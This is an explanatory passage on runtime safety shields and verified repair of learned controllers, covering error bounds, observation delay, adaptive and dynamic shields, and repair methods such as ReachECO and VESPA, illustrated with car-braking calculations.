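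The error band ε covers the difference between the formula and the recorded transitions. Even small errors in each step can add up to a large one. If the car brakes at 4.5 instead of 5 metres per second squared, its speed after one step of 0.1 seconds is 19.55 instead of 19.5 metres per second, and its position differs by only 2.5 millimetres. But the error has the same direction at every step, so it adds 4.4 metres to the braking distance over the whole manoeuvre. A band of 0.05 metres per second would be wide enough to cover it, because the reachable sets allow for the worst error at every step.

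Wang and Zhu's probabilistic safety proof allows the real next state to fall outside the band occasionally. If the probability of such a miss is below δ for every state and action, the system is still safe at step t with a probability of at least

(1 − δ)ᵗ

With δ at 0.001, the bound is about 0.82 after 200 steps. To guarantee 99% over 200 steps, δ would have to be about 0.00005, or one miss in 20,000 steps. The actual probability of staying safe can be much higher than the bound, because a state outside the band may still lie inside the verified region.

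Wang and Zhu assume that δ is small when there is enough data, but they don't calculate it. If the formula is already fixed and the designers set ε to the largest error in a fresh set of independent transitions, they need about 3/δ transitions to be 95% confident that the chance of a miss is below δ. For a δ of one in 20,000, that means about 60,000 transitions. Even then, the estimate would apply only to the mix of states and actions in the sample, while the theorem needs a bound for each state and action separately. VELM also uses the same data to fit the formula and to set the band, which tends to make the band too narrow.

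### What past data can leave out

An error band is a poor guide to situations that never occurred in the data. Suppose a car's records contain only gentle braking, up to 3 metres per second squared, and the car always slowed exactly as commanded. The formula v′ = v − 0.1u fits these records perfectly, so the band has almost no width. In an emergency the shield commands 5, but the tyres slip and the car slows at only 4.5, an error the data could not have revealed.

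Shielding can make such gaps in the data worse. After the first runs, VELM collects its data with the shield in place, so few of the later records come from states near failure. Rare events cause a similar problem. If a road has one icy patch and the car has never driven over it, the band doesn't allow for ice.

VELM saves time by checking new transitions against the band and learning a new model only when one falls outside it. On nine of the ten tasks, model learning took less than a minute in total. Cruise control took about eight minutes, perhaps because the lead car's random acceleration kept producing transitions outside the band. The check improves the next shield, but it comes too late to protect the run that revealed the error.

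### Error bounds that vary with the state

A single band also has the same width for familiar and unfamiliar states. Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, calculate a separate error bound for each state. Their model combines a neural network with a Gaussian process. For each state variable, the prediction error at state x is, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, no larger than

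σ(x)√(B² − γ) + √(½λ(x) ln(2/δ))

Here σ(x) is the uncertainty of the prediction, which grows with distance from the data. B limits how irregular the true dynamics can be, and γ is a correction calculated from the data. The second term allows for noise in the data, and λ(x) measures how strongly that noise affects the prediction at x. In the braking example, if the records contained only gentle braking, σ(x) would be larger for hard braking than for gentle braking, so the shield would leave more room.

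The bound assumes that the dynamics are smooth enough for the chosen B, that the noise has a known limit, and that the samples are independent. Data alone can't establish the smoothness assumption, because the dynamics could change abruptly between two samples. A tyre that suddenly loses its grip might violate it. Without a limit on the noise, permanent safety would be unattainable, as it was for Li and Bastani's shield.

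To build the shield, Reed and Lahijanian divide the state space into cells. For each cell and action, they calculate the lowest and highest probability of moving to every other cell, allowing for model error, noise and the size of the cells. The shield then removes actions until the worst-case probability of breaking the safety rule is below their threshold of 5%.

The first test of this method used a simple system with two state variables and 1,000 recorded transitions for each action. The shielded system stayed safe in 1,000-step simulations from a million random starting states. In a harder test, a simulated satellite had to keep its battery above 20% and its reaction wheels, which control where it points, below a maximum speed. The model had six inputs and used 125,000 transitions for each of the satellite's modes. Computing the cells' transition probabilities took 17 hours, and deriving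 the shield from them took less than five minutes.

The satellite's shield guaranteed safety for only two one-minute steps, and it could do so in 59.6% of the cells. In another 20.4%, no action was good enough. The rest are presumably cells that already count as failure. When Reed and Lahijanian required permanent safety instead, they found no safe action in any cell. They suggest that the six inputs leave out important information, such as the direction of the wheels' combined momentum.

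In simulation, the shield did much better than its guarantee. Reed and Lahijanian simulated 1,000 satellites that chose their modes at random for up to ten orbits, or roughly 900 decisions in a low orbit. All of them failed early without the shield, mostly because they ran out of power, and none failed with it. The two-step proof can't explain that result by itself. Two minutes' warning may be enough for a satellite because its battery drains slowly, but two control steps would not be enough for a car at high speed.

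### Old observations

By the time a measurement reaches the shield, the system has moved. If a car is closing on an object ahead at a steady 20 metres per second and the sensor reading is 0.2 seconds old, a reading of 44 metres means the real distance is 40 metres. The shield can correct for this by running the model forward from the old reading, using the commands it has sent since then.

What it can't reconstruct is the disturbance during that time. Suppose the lead car could have braked at 5 metres per second squared throughout the 0.2 seconds. The gap would have shrunk by 4.1 metres and the closing speed would have risen to 21 metres per second. Stopping the approach from there takes

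21² / 10 = 44.1 metres

even if the lead car then holds its speed. The shield therefore has to begin full braking when the reading shows 48.2 metres, not 44. In general, it has to compute every state that the system could be in by now and choose an action that is safe for all of them.

*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Graz University of Technology, extends shields to handle delayed observations. It treats shielding as a game in which the controller must choose actions before seeing the latest state, and includes tests in a grid world and in the driving simulator Carla.

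### The time until the next decision

The 42-metre limit for a car that holds its speed already allows for the time until the next decision, but only if that time is always 0.1 seconds. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use the longest possible time T in a similar rule for a train that must stop before a point e. The train at position x with speed v may accelerate at a rate A only if

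x + vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)² / (2B) ≤ e

where B is its braking rate. As for the car, the rule adds the distance covered before the next decision to the braking distance afterwards. The proof allows the next decision to come early but not late.

Suppose the car's computer normally makes a decision every 0.1 seconds but occasionally misses two in a row. Up to 0.3 seconds could then pass before the next decision, so the shield would have to refuse to let the car hold its speed when the gap is 46 metres, rather than 42. If observation delay also makes the readings 0.2 seconds old, the shield has to refuse when they show 50 metres, even if the lead car never brakes.

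### Computing time

Neural networks make the timing harder to predict. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* explains that the software and the graphics processors that run them are designed to be fast on average, so a single answer can take much longer than usual. Computing time varies even more when several networks share a processor. A margin based on the average computing time would therefore sometimes be too small.

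Having the backup controller take over after a deadline, as in the design by Schürmann and colleagues, solves part of this problem, but the shield must still account for the waiting time. If it waits 0.05 seconds for the network before it brakes, a car closing at 20 metres per second covers another metre.

The deadline works only if the backup controller also runs on time. If it shares an operating system with the network, whatever slows the network may slow the backup too. Earlier designs therefore ran the neural and safety-critical software on separate computers, which adds weight and uses more space and power. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* instead describes a design that runs both on one chip with a hypervisor, which keeps several operating systems isolated from one another. The network runs under an ordinary system such as Linux. The sensors, motors, safety monitor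 and backup controller run under a real-time system, which is built to meet deadlines. The hypervisor also partitions the chip's cache and reserves memory bandwidth, so heavy work on one side is less likely to slow the other. A hardware fault in the chip could still stop both sides, a risk that separate computers reduce.

### Measuring the brakes while driving

Designers who don't know a car's exact braking rate can assume the worst, but this may make the shield act far too early. If the rate could be anywhere between 3 and 5 metres per second squared, the shield must brake a car travelling at 20 metres per second when it still has 66.7 metres to stop. Once measurements show that the rate is at least 4.5, the shield can wait until 44.4 metres remain.

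Feng and colleagues build shields that adapt in this way. In one version of their train example, the actual acceleration is

a = θu + φ

where u is the commanded acceleration and the train doesn't know θ or φ. The shield keeps a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ. When the train brakes as hard as it can, with u = −B, it can count on a braking rate of at least

θ_low × B − φ_high

Feng and colleagues prove the braking rule in advance for all possible values of the bounds. While the train runs, the shield only fills in the current values. It tightens the bounds as measurements arrive, so the safe region grows without a new proof.

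The measurements are noisy, so the shield has to average them. Suppose the car really brakes at 5 metres per second squared, each measurement has a standard error of 0.5, and the designers accept a one-in-a-million chance that the bound is wrong. Even if a single measurement is exactly right, the shield has to subtract 2.4 from it, which puts the limit at 76 metres. With an average of 100 independent measurements, the shield subtracts only 0.24, and the limit falls to 42 metres.

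Every such estimate uses up part of a safety budget, the total probability of error that the designers accept. When the budget runs out, the shield stops updating the bounds. The chance of ever failing stays within the budget however long the system runs, whereas VELM's guarantee gets weaker with every step.

A learned policy decides when to use the budget and how many measurements to average. It can use information about where the measurements were made but not their values, because it could otherwise discard unfavorable ones and make the brakes look better than they are. For the same reason, the shield never uses a measurement in more than one control step.

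Feng and colleagues compared adaptive shields with fixed ones that never update their bounds. The scores are average rewards, and higher is better:

| Task | No shield | Fixed shield | Adaptive shield | Crashes in training without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train going back and forth over a hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on irregular tracks, precise sensors | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
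| Train on smoother tracks, noisy sensors | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

Neither the fixed nor the adaptive shield allowed a crash during or after training, so adapting the shield improved performance without reducing safety. The difference was clearest in the bridge task, where the robot can see the bridge only when it is nearby and its lamp is on. It never learned to cross with a fixed shield, but with the adaptive shield it learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. Shielding added at most 15% to the training time.

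The bounds on θ and φ can only tighten, which is correct if the true values never change. If the brakes wear after the shield has measured them, the old bound becomes false and the shield acts too late. Feng and colleagues handle a related problem in another version of the train example, where the slope of the track varies. They assume a maximum change per metre in the slope's effect and loosen the bound by that amount for each metre the train moves. A shield could perhaps treat wear the same way, loosening its bounds over time until new measurements arrive, but its designers would have to know how quickly the brakes can wear.

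### When the machine changes

Changes that engineers make deliberately, such as fitting different brakes or adding equipment that makes a vehicle heavier, are easier to handle. The danger is that nobody updates the shield. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, propose an automatic check. Engineers usually keep several models of a machine, and each one restricts the values that the shield may assume. The shield is consistent if its values satisfy every restriction. When an engineer changes a model and the check fails, a rule copies the new values into the shield.

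Their test vehicle is a simulated robot that has to reach a goal among ten round obstacles. The shield requires

distance − mv² / (2F) ≥ 0

for every obstacle, where m is the robot's mass, v its speed towards the obstacle and F its maximum braking force. The second term is the braking distance. To choose actions quickly, the shield uses a linear approximation of this rule and adds a margin for the approximation error.

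If the car has a mass of 1,600 kilograms and a braking force of 8,000 newtons, it slows at 5 metres per second squared. By the same formula, adding 200 kilograms of passengers and luggage without changing the braking force moves its limit at 20 metres per second from 40 to 45 metres.

Stolz and colleagues trained five controllers on a robot with a mass of 1 and a braking force of 2. They then ran each controller 100 times per setting, varying the mass from 0.4 to 1.6 and the braking force from 0.5 to 3.5. When the shield kept its old values, collisions occurred mainly at low braking forces and high masses, where the real braking distance was longer than those values implied. Updating the shield eliminated the collisions. The updated shield intervened more often when the brakes were weak. It restricted the controller less when they were strong, and the robot then reached its goal more often.

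In these tests, updating the shield's model mattered much more than retraining the controller. Retraining after the update made little difference in most settings, although it helped when the robot could accelerate harder than before. Stolz and colleagues think retraining would matter more for complex systems and for controllers that operate closer to their limits.

The simulation had no noise, and it gave the shield the exact new mass and braking force. On a real vehicle, the check can react only to changes that appear in one of the models. It would respond to an engineer's decision to install weaker brakes, but not to gradual wear that nobody has measured. Measurements like those of Feng and colleagues could supply the missing values.

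### When the requirements change

A shield can also become outdated when the machine stays the same but there are new states to avoid, as when a robot discovers obstacles while moving through an unfamiliar building. Computing a new shield each time could take too long, and preparing one for every possible arrangement of obstacles is infeasible, since even a map of 20 by 20 cells has 2⁴⁰⁰ arrangements.

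Corsi and colleagues build their dynamic shields partly in advance, computing one shield for each grid cell as if that cell contained the only obstacle. When the robot detects several obstacles, it keeps only the actions that all the corresponding shields allow, then repeats the backward computation to remove dead ends. The advance computation took about 3 minutes for the coarsest grid and 19 minutes for the finest. Updates during operation took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds on average, up to five times faster than computing a new shield.

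Even so, many updates would take longer than the robot's control step of 0.1 seconds. To protect the robot from obstacles it can't see yet, Corsi and colleagues treat everything beyond its field of view as an obstacle, so the current shield can always keep the robot inside the area it has already seen. If the robot's position is unsafe under the new shield, the old one stays in force until a new shield covers the robot's position. The old shield could also stay in force while a new one is being computed, although the proof treats each update as instantaneous. The new shield would then have to cover the robot's position when the computation ends rather than when it begins.

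Under this rule, a car would always have to be able to stop within its sensor range, as if an obstacle stood at the edge. With a range of 60 metres, a braking deceleration of 5 metres per second squared and a decision every 0.1 seconds, the car would have to stay below 24 metres per second. At that speed, it travels 2.4 metres before the next decision and needs another 57.6 metres to stop.

The handover is safe only if the obstacles stay still. If a person walks into an area that the old shield treats as free, the shield's guarantee no longer holds. In simulations with stationary obstacles, the robot never collided, but it sometimes got stuck.

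## Tracing a verified failure back to the action that caused it

A failed safety proof shows where a controller might fail, but not which action to change. Suppose a verifier computes the reachable sets of a neural controller and finds that the set at step 25 overlaps the unsafe set. The mistake could be at step 24 or twenty steps earlier. Before deployment, engineers can work backwards from the failure to the last step where a different action would have helped, and correct the controller there instead of relying on a shield to catch the mistake every time.

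### Searching backwards for a way out

ReachECO, a repair procedure by Kresse and colleagues, automates this search. It works on controllers that divide the state space into small boxes, called cells, and take the same action everywhere in a cell. The controllers used to test it are trained by gradient descent, as neural networks are, but they can be written out exactly as digital circuits made of small lookup tables, so the verifier never has to approximate a network's output.

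The procedure starts with forward reachability. For each box of possible states, the verifier applies the cell's action, computes a box that contains every possible next state, and cuts this box along the cell borders so that each piece again has a single action. A box passes if the system avoids the unsafe set throughout the control step and the next states avoid every known losing region. At first, the unsafe set may be the only known losing region.

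When a box fails, ReachECO looks for another action that would let it pass. If there is none, that step is already too late. ReachECO then goes back to the box that led there and looks for an action that works for two steps. If that fails too, it goes back once more and requires three. A safe continuation of three steps means that

there is a safe action a₀ from the box, such that
from every possible next box there is a safe action a₁, such that
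from every possible box after that there is a safe action a₂

This has the same form as a safety game, but the model contains no wind or other disturbance. One box can lead to several next boxes because it may spread over several cells, and the piece in each cell may need a different action.

The braking example shows how the search works. The car is closing at 20 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared and chooses an action every 0.1 seconds. Suppose the gap starts at 50 metres and the controller always holds the car's speed. The forward analysis finds a collision at step 25, one step after the gap was 2 metres. One step of full braking from 2 metres would leave a gap of 2.5 centimetres, so the first repair is to brake there. The next forward pass fails one step later, at a point where no action helps. The search returns to 2 metres, where it now needs two safe steps,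 then tries 4 metres with three steps, and so on. It succeeds at 16 metres, because nine steps of full braking cover 15.975 metres. That repair also fails one step later. Further rounds move the braking point back to 22 metres, then 26, and eventually 42, where the car can lose all its closing speed before it collides.

Much of this work is repetitive, so ReachECO stores losing regions as it finds them. It marks a box as lost if every allowed action leads only to boxes already marked lost. A forward pass then fails as soon as it reaches a stored region, which is closer to the real mistake. If the whole losing set were stored from the start, the car example would need only one search of one step, at 42 metres.

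Some failures are false alarms. To save time, the verifier merges boxes in the same cell into one larger box, which may include states that none of the original boxes contained. Before searching backwards from a merged box, ReachECO repeats the step that produced it without merging. If the failure disappears, no repair is needed.

### Combining the repairs

Each successful search produces a constraint on which actions the controller may take in certain cells. Constraints from different failures can conflict, because a cell can have only one action. ReachECO therefore keeps all the safe continuations it has found for each failure and passes them to a solver, which looks for one set of actions that satisfies every constraint and stays close to the original controller. If no such set exists, ReachECO goes further back from some of the conflicting failures, where it may have more options.

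The repaired controller is

π′(x) = π₀(x) + Σ g_q(x) Δ_q

where π₀ is the original controller, g_q(x) is 1 if x lies in the repaired cell q and 0 otherwise, and Δ_q is the correction for that cell. Outside the repaired cells, the controller does exactly what it did before. The procedure takes its name from engineering change orders, the small patches that chip designers apply to a finished circuit instead of redesigning it.

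A new action leads to new states, so the forward analysis resumes from the earliest step that the repair could affect. ReachECO stops when it reaches its step limit without a failure, or when every state reachable at one step was already in the set reachable at the step before. In the second case, the proof holds for any number of steps.

Kresse and colleagues prove three things about the procedure:

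- **Soundness.** If ReachECO returns a controller with a proof for H steps, no run from the starting set enters the unsafe set during those steps. If the proof has no time limit, no run ever does.
- **Termination.** With finitely many cells, actions and steps, the procedure always ends, either with a repaired controller or with the answer "unknown". Roughly, each repair rules out the controller that has just failed, and there are only finitely many to try.
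- **Relative completeness.** If some controller that uses only the actions in the search would pass the verifier's checks, ReachECO finds one that does, provided the solver doesn't run out of time.

The third result, "unknown", depends on the verifier and on which actions the search tries, so it doesn't show that no safe controller exists. Over-approximation can make a safe controller fail the checks, and a search that tries only full braking will miss cases where the car could have swerved.

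### How far back the search had to go

Kresse and colleagues first tested ReachECO on five cruise-control policies. The benchmark's cars have impossibly strong brakes that decelerate them at up to 100 metres per second squared, about ten times gravity, but the original policies still crashed in 12% to 33% of simulated runs. ReachECO repaired all five and proved them safe for unlimited time. Within the chosen distance, the starting set covered about 96% of the states from which an approaching car could still avoid a crash.

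With starting distances of up to 30 metres, the time for verification and repair depended heavily on how much of the losing set was available:

| Information about the losing set | Average time |
|---|---|
| Only the unsafe set, with nothing stored | 163 s |
| Only the unsafe set, with losing regions stored during the search | 29 s |
| An estimate computed in advance | 11 s |
| The exact losing set | 3 s |

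The exact set reduced every search to a single step. Without it, many searches had to cover three to seven steps. That range fits the physics, since a car 30 metres away can still be saved at closing speeds up to about 77 metres per second, and losing that speed takes nearly eight control steps. When nothing is stored, the search depth is the number of steps before the failure at which the controller had to act differently, which is close to the lead time missing from the shield experiments.

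Search depth is also the main obstacle to using the method on longer problems. With starting distances of up to 100 metres, some searches had to cover 11 steps or more. The general search tries 11 braking and acceleration levels at each step, so 11 steps allow about 285 billion possible sequences. This search was no longer feasible without the exact losing set. A search limited to full braking took 19 seconds, while the general search took 2 seconds with the exact set.

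The repairs were fairly local. In the 100-metre test, they changed the action in 8% of states with the exact losing set and in 13% with the full-braking search, mostly near the edge of the losing set. Retraining the same policies on their failures also led to a proof, but it changed the action in 97% of states. In another baseline, ordinary networks were trained further with a reward for keeping their distance, and none of them was safe in every test. ReachECO's repairs also raised the average reward from 2,434 to 3,861, because the original policies lost so much reward in crashes.

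Docking2D is a version of the spacecraft-docking benchmark that no competition tool could solve for its full starting set. Kresse and colleagues certified three of their own controllers from a larger starting set, following them for more than 850 steps until the spacecraft docked. The comparison somewhat favors ReachECO, because the competition tools had to analyze an ordinary neural network. The work took between 15 minutes and just over an hour per controller. One controller needed no repair, another needed changes in 5 cells, and the third needed changes in 3,309, which is fewer than one cell in 100,000.

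Nearly all the docking searches needed only one step, and 21 needed two. As the spacecraft approaches the dock, the benchmark's speed limit falls by only about 0.001 m/s in each step, while a thruster can change the speed by about 0.08 m/s, so a late correction usually still works. The controller that needed no repair broke the speed limit in 4.4% of simulated runs that began at other points around the dock. All of those failures started outside the certified region, where the proof does not guarantee safety.

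In Car2D, a car has to steer past two obstacles. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but its proof failed at the third step. ReachECO repaired it in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells, using 1,358 searches of one step, 88 of two and 7 of three. The simulated runs hardly ever visited some of the repaired cells. The proof requires these repairs, but they may prevent rare crashes or may only remove states that the over-approximation had added.

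### Going back a fixed number of steps

A simpler approach is to choose in advance how many steps to trace back. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) does this for decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the pole leans more than 3 degrees to the left. Like the cells in ReachECO, the branches of a tree divide the state space into boxes with one action each. When part of a reachable set breaks the safety rule, VESPA runs the dynamics backwards from that part through the recorded actions for the chosen number of steps. It then retrains the tree, starting half of the practice runs in the region it has found and half in the usual starting states. Finally, it verifies the new tree and repeats the cycle.

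Ordinary training might never visit these regions. One tree that König and colleagues tested was a distilled copy of a neural network with a nearly perfect average reward. It failed before step 200 in 12 of 100 million simulated runs. A test of 1,000 runs would have about a one-in-8,000 chance of revealing a failure.

On the CartPole benchmark, where the proof has to cover 200 steps, VESPA goes back 10 steps from a failure. König and colleagues chose this number after trying 2, 6, 10 and 14. Over 48 runs, the average number of steps with a safety proof rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7. The same procedure without the failure regions reached at least 85.2. Much of the gain therefore came from further training and from keeping a new tree only if it could be verified for at least as many steps as the previous one. But two rounds of training with the regions achieved about as much as ten without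 them.

No CartPole run reached a proof for all 200 steps. The verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs, so the final average is only a lower bound. The average reward also fell from 496 to 423. König and colleagues suspect this happened because the practice runs ended at step 200, while the reward counts up to 500 steps.

The second task, MountainCar, instead requires a car with a weak engine to reach the top of a hill within 200 steps, which it can do only by rolling back and forth in a valley to build momentum. The mistake that causes a missed deadline may occur at the very beginning, so VESPA traces the failure all the way back to the starting states. Within five rounds it produced a tree with a complete proof in 53 of 60 runs, compared with 46 of 60 without the failure regions. The average reward rose from 84 to 92.

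Going back a fixed number of steps from a failure works only if that number suits the system. In the braking example, a car that holds its speed is 20 metres away ten steps before the collision, and no action can prevent the collision from there. Retraining from that point would teach the controller nothing about when to brake. Going back 21 steps would put the car at 42 metres, where it could still brake just in time. But a car closing at 10 metres per second needs only about 10 metres to lose that speed, so 11 steps would be enough. ReachECO works out how far back to go for each failure, while VESPA goes back the same number of steps for all failures and doesn't check whether they can still be avoided from the region it reaches.

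However, VESPA avoids the computationally intensive search over sequences of actions, and its training can change how the tree behaves over a whole run. But retraining can alter actions anywhere in the state space, and the next tree is not guaranteed to be better. VESPA therefore discards any tree that does worse in verification.

### Shielding only where the proof fails

Engineers can also use failed proofs to decide where a shield is needed, without changing the controller. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) divide the network's possible inputs into regions and try to prove that its action is safe throughout each one. A fast sampling method proposes the safe regions, and an exact verifier then checks them. At runtime, the shield is active only in regions that were not proved safe.

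Five networks for a simple navigation task had no collisions in 100 random trials, yet the verifier found inputs for which each would have hit a wall, so there is good reason to keep a shield for such inputs. A shield that checked every action prevented all collisions and replaced only 5% to 11% of the actions, but it made the system 31 to 40 times slower than without a shield. With the proofs, the shield was active 29% to 45% of the time, and the system was 13 to 22 times slower. Preparing the proofs took about two hours per network.

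Once thousands of small regions have been verified, the system has to check at every step whether its current input is in an unsafe one. There were about 60,000 unsafe regions on average, so Corsi and colleagues merged neighbouring ones into larger regions. These can include some safe inputs, so the shield activates more often than necessary, but it still activates for every input in the original unsafe regions.

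In a second task, which used a robot with a laser scanner, the proofs reduced the slowdown from about 4.5 times to between 1.5 and 3.6 times. However, Corsi and colleagues skipped the exact verification to save time, so the guarantee for this task is only statistical. The robot could also hit an obstacle between two laser beams, where neither the network nor the shield can detect it.

The safety rules in both tasks concern a single step. In the first, the robot must not move further in any direction than the distance to the nearest obstacle. This rule is enough for a robot without momentum. For a fast car, the rule itself would have to exclude the losing set, because the method doesn't trace failures back to earlier actions.

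### Repairing a proof after deployment

The same question arises in space when a new obstacle appears after deployment: how large an area around it needs a new policy or a new proof? Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, start with a network that already has a barrier certificate, positive in unsafe states and never above zero in reachable ones. They draw a box around the new obstacle, keep the old certificate B outside it, and look for a new one inside:

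V(x) = B(x) outside the box
V(x) = αB_new(x) inside the box

where α is a positive scaling factor. At every step the combined function must satisfy

V(x′) ≤ λV(x)

for some λ between 0 and 1. If V is at or below zero now, it can rise towards zero but never past it. The condition must also hold when the system enters or leaves the box, so a separate check compares the two certificates at the border.

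The repair has three stages, starting with the one that needs the least computation. The certificate is a small neural network, so the first stage leaves the policy unchanged and refits only the last layer of an existing certificate. Finding the new weights is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. If no weights work, the second stage also adjusts the policy inside the box. The third retrains both the policy and the certificate, again only inside the box.

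Lv and colleagues added five obstacles, one after another, to each of four simulated systems. The repair succeeded in all 20 cases. Repairing for the first obstacle took between 50 seconds and about 16 minutes, and most later repairs took between 11 and 86 seconds, because a certificate repaired for one obstacle was a good starting point for the next. Retraining the whole system from scratch failed to produce a proof within two hours in 17 of the 20 cases. After all five repairs, the average reward was 16% lower than the original policy's.

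Box size mattered a great deal. At 60% of the default size, all three stages failed on all four systems. At 140%, the first stage was no longer enough on any of them. Small boxes probably fail because the system is already in the losing set when it enters them. When a car approaches a parked truck at 20 metres per second, no new policy can prevent a crash by taking control 30 metres away. Lv and colleagues suggest starting with a small box and enlarging it whenever the repair fails, which amounts to searching backwards in space instead of time.

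### Repair compared with a runtime shield

Lv and colleagues also compared their repairs with the planning-based shield of Banerjee and colleagues. They ran each system 200 times with one, two and three new obstacles:

| System and number of obstacles | Time for repair | Time for shielding | Shield interventions | Success with repair | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1, one | 68 s | 270 s | 622 | 100% | 100% |
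| B1, three | 96 s | 573 s | 1,354 | 100% | 97% |
| B2, one | 50 s | 102 s | 241 | 100% | 100% |
| B2, three | 115 s | 159 s | 389 | 100% | 99% |
| Mountain car, three | 379 s | 1,010 s | 2,360 | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum, three | 1,102 s | 1,841 s | 5,789 | 100% | 100% |

The repaired systems also earned a higher reward in every test. But the number of runs largely determines which method is faster, because repair is done once and the shield adds time to every run. Dividing the shield's total time by 200 shows that repair would take less time overall after 33 to 180 runs, depending on the system and the number of obstacles. For an obstacle that disappears after ten runs, the shield would have been much faster. Lv and colleagues accept this point and claim an advantage only for lasting changes.

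A robot that has just detected an obstacle also can't keep driving during the one-time, 50-second search for a new certificate. It has to stop somewhere safe or rely on a shield until the repair is finished.

Repair before deployment doesn't have this problem. A search like ReachECO's can take hours to find the last useful moment. The finished controller needs no runtime check or backup controller, and it avoids handing control back and forth because the correction is part of the policy. Kresse and colleagues compare the result to a shield compiled into the controller in advance.

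A shield still works after engineers retrain the network, whereas a ReachECO patch fits only the controller it was made for. The proof for a patched controller covers only the chosen starting set and the exact dynamics in the model. Kresse and colleagues have tested the method only on systems with up to four state variables. A patched controller will act too late if the brakes get weaker, as will a shield with a fixed model.
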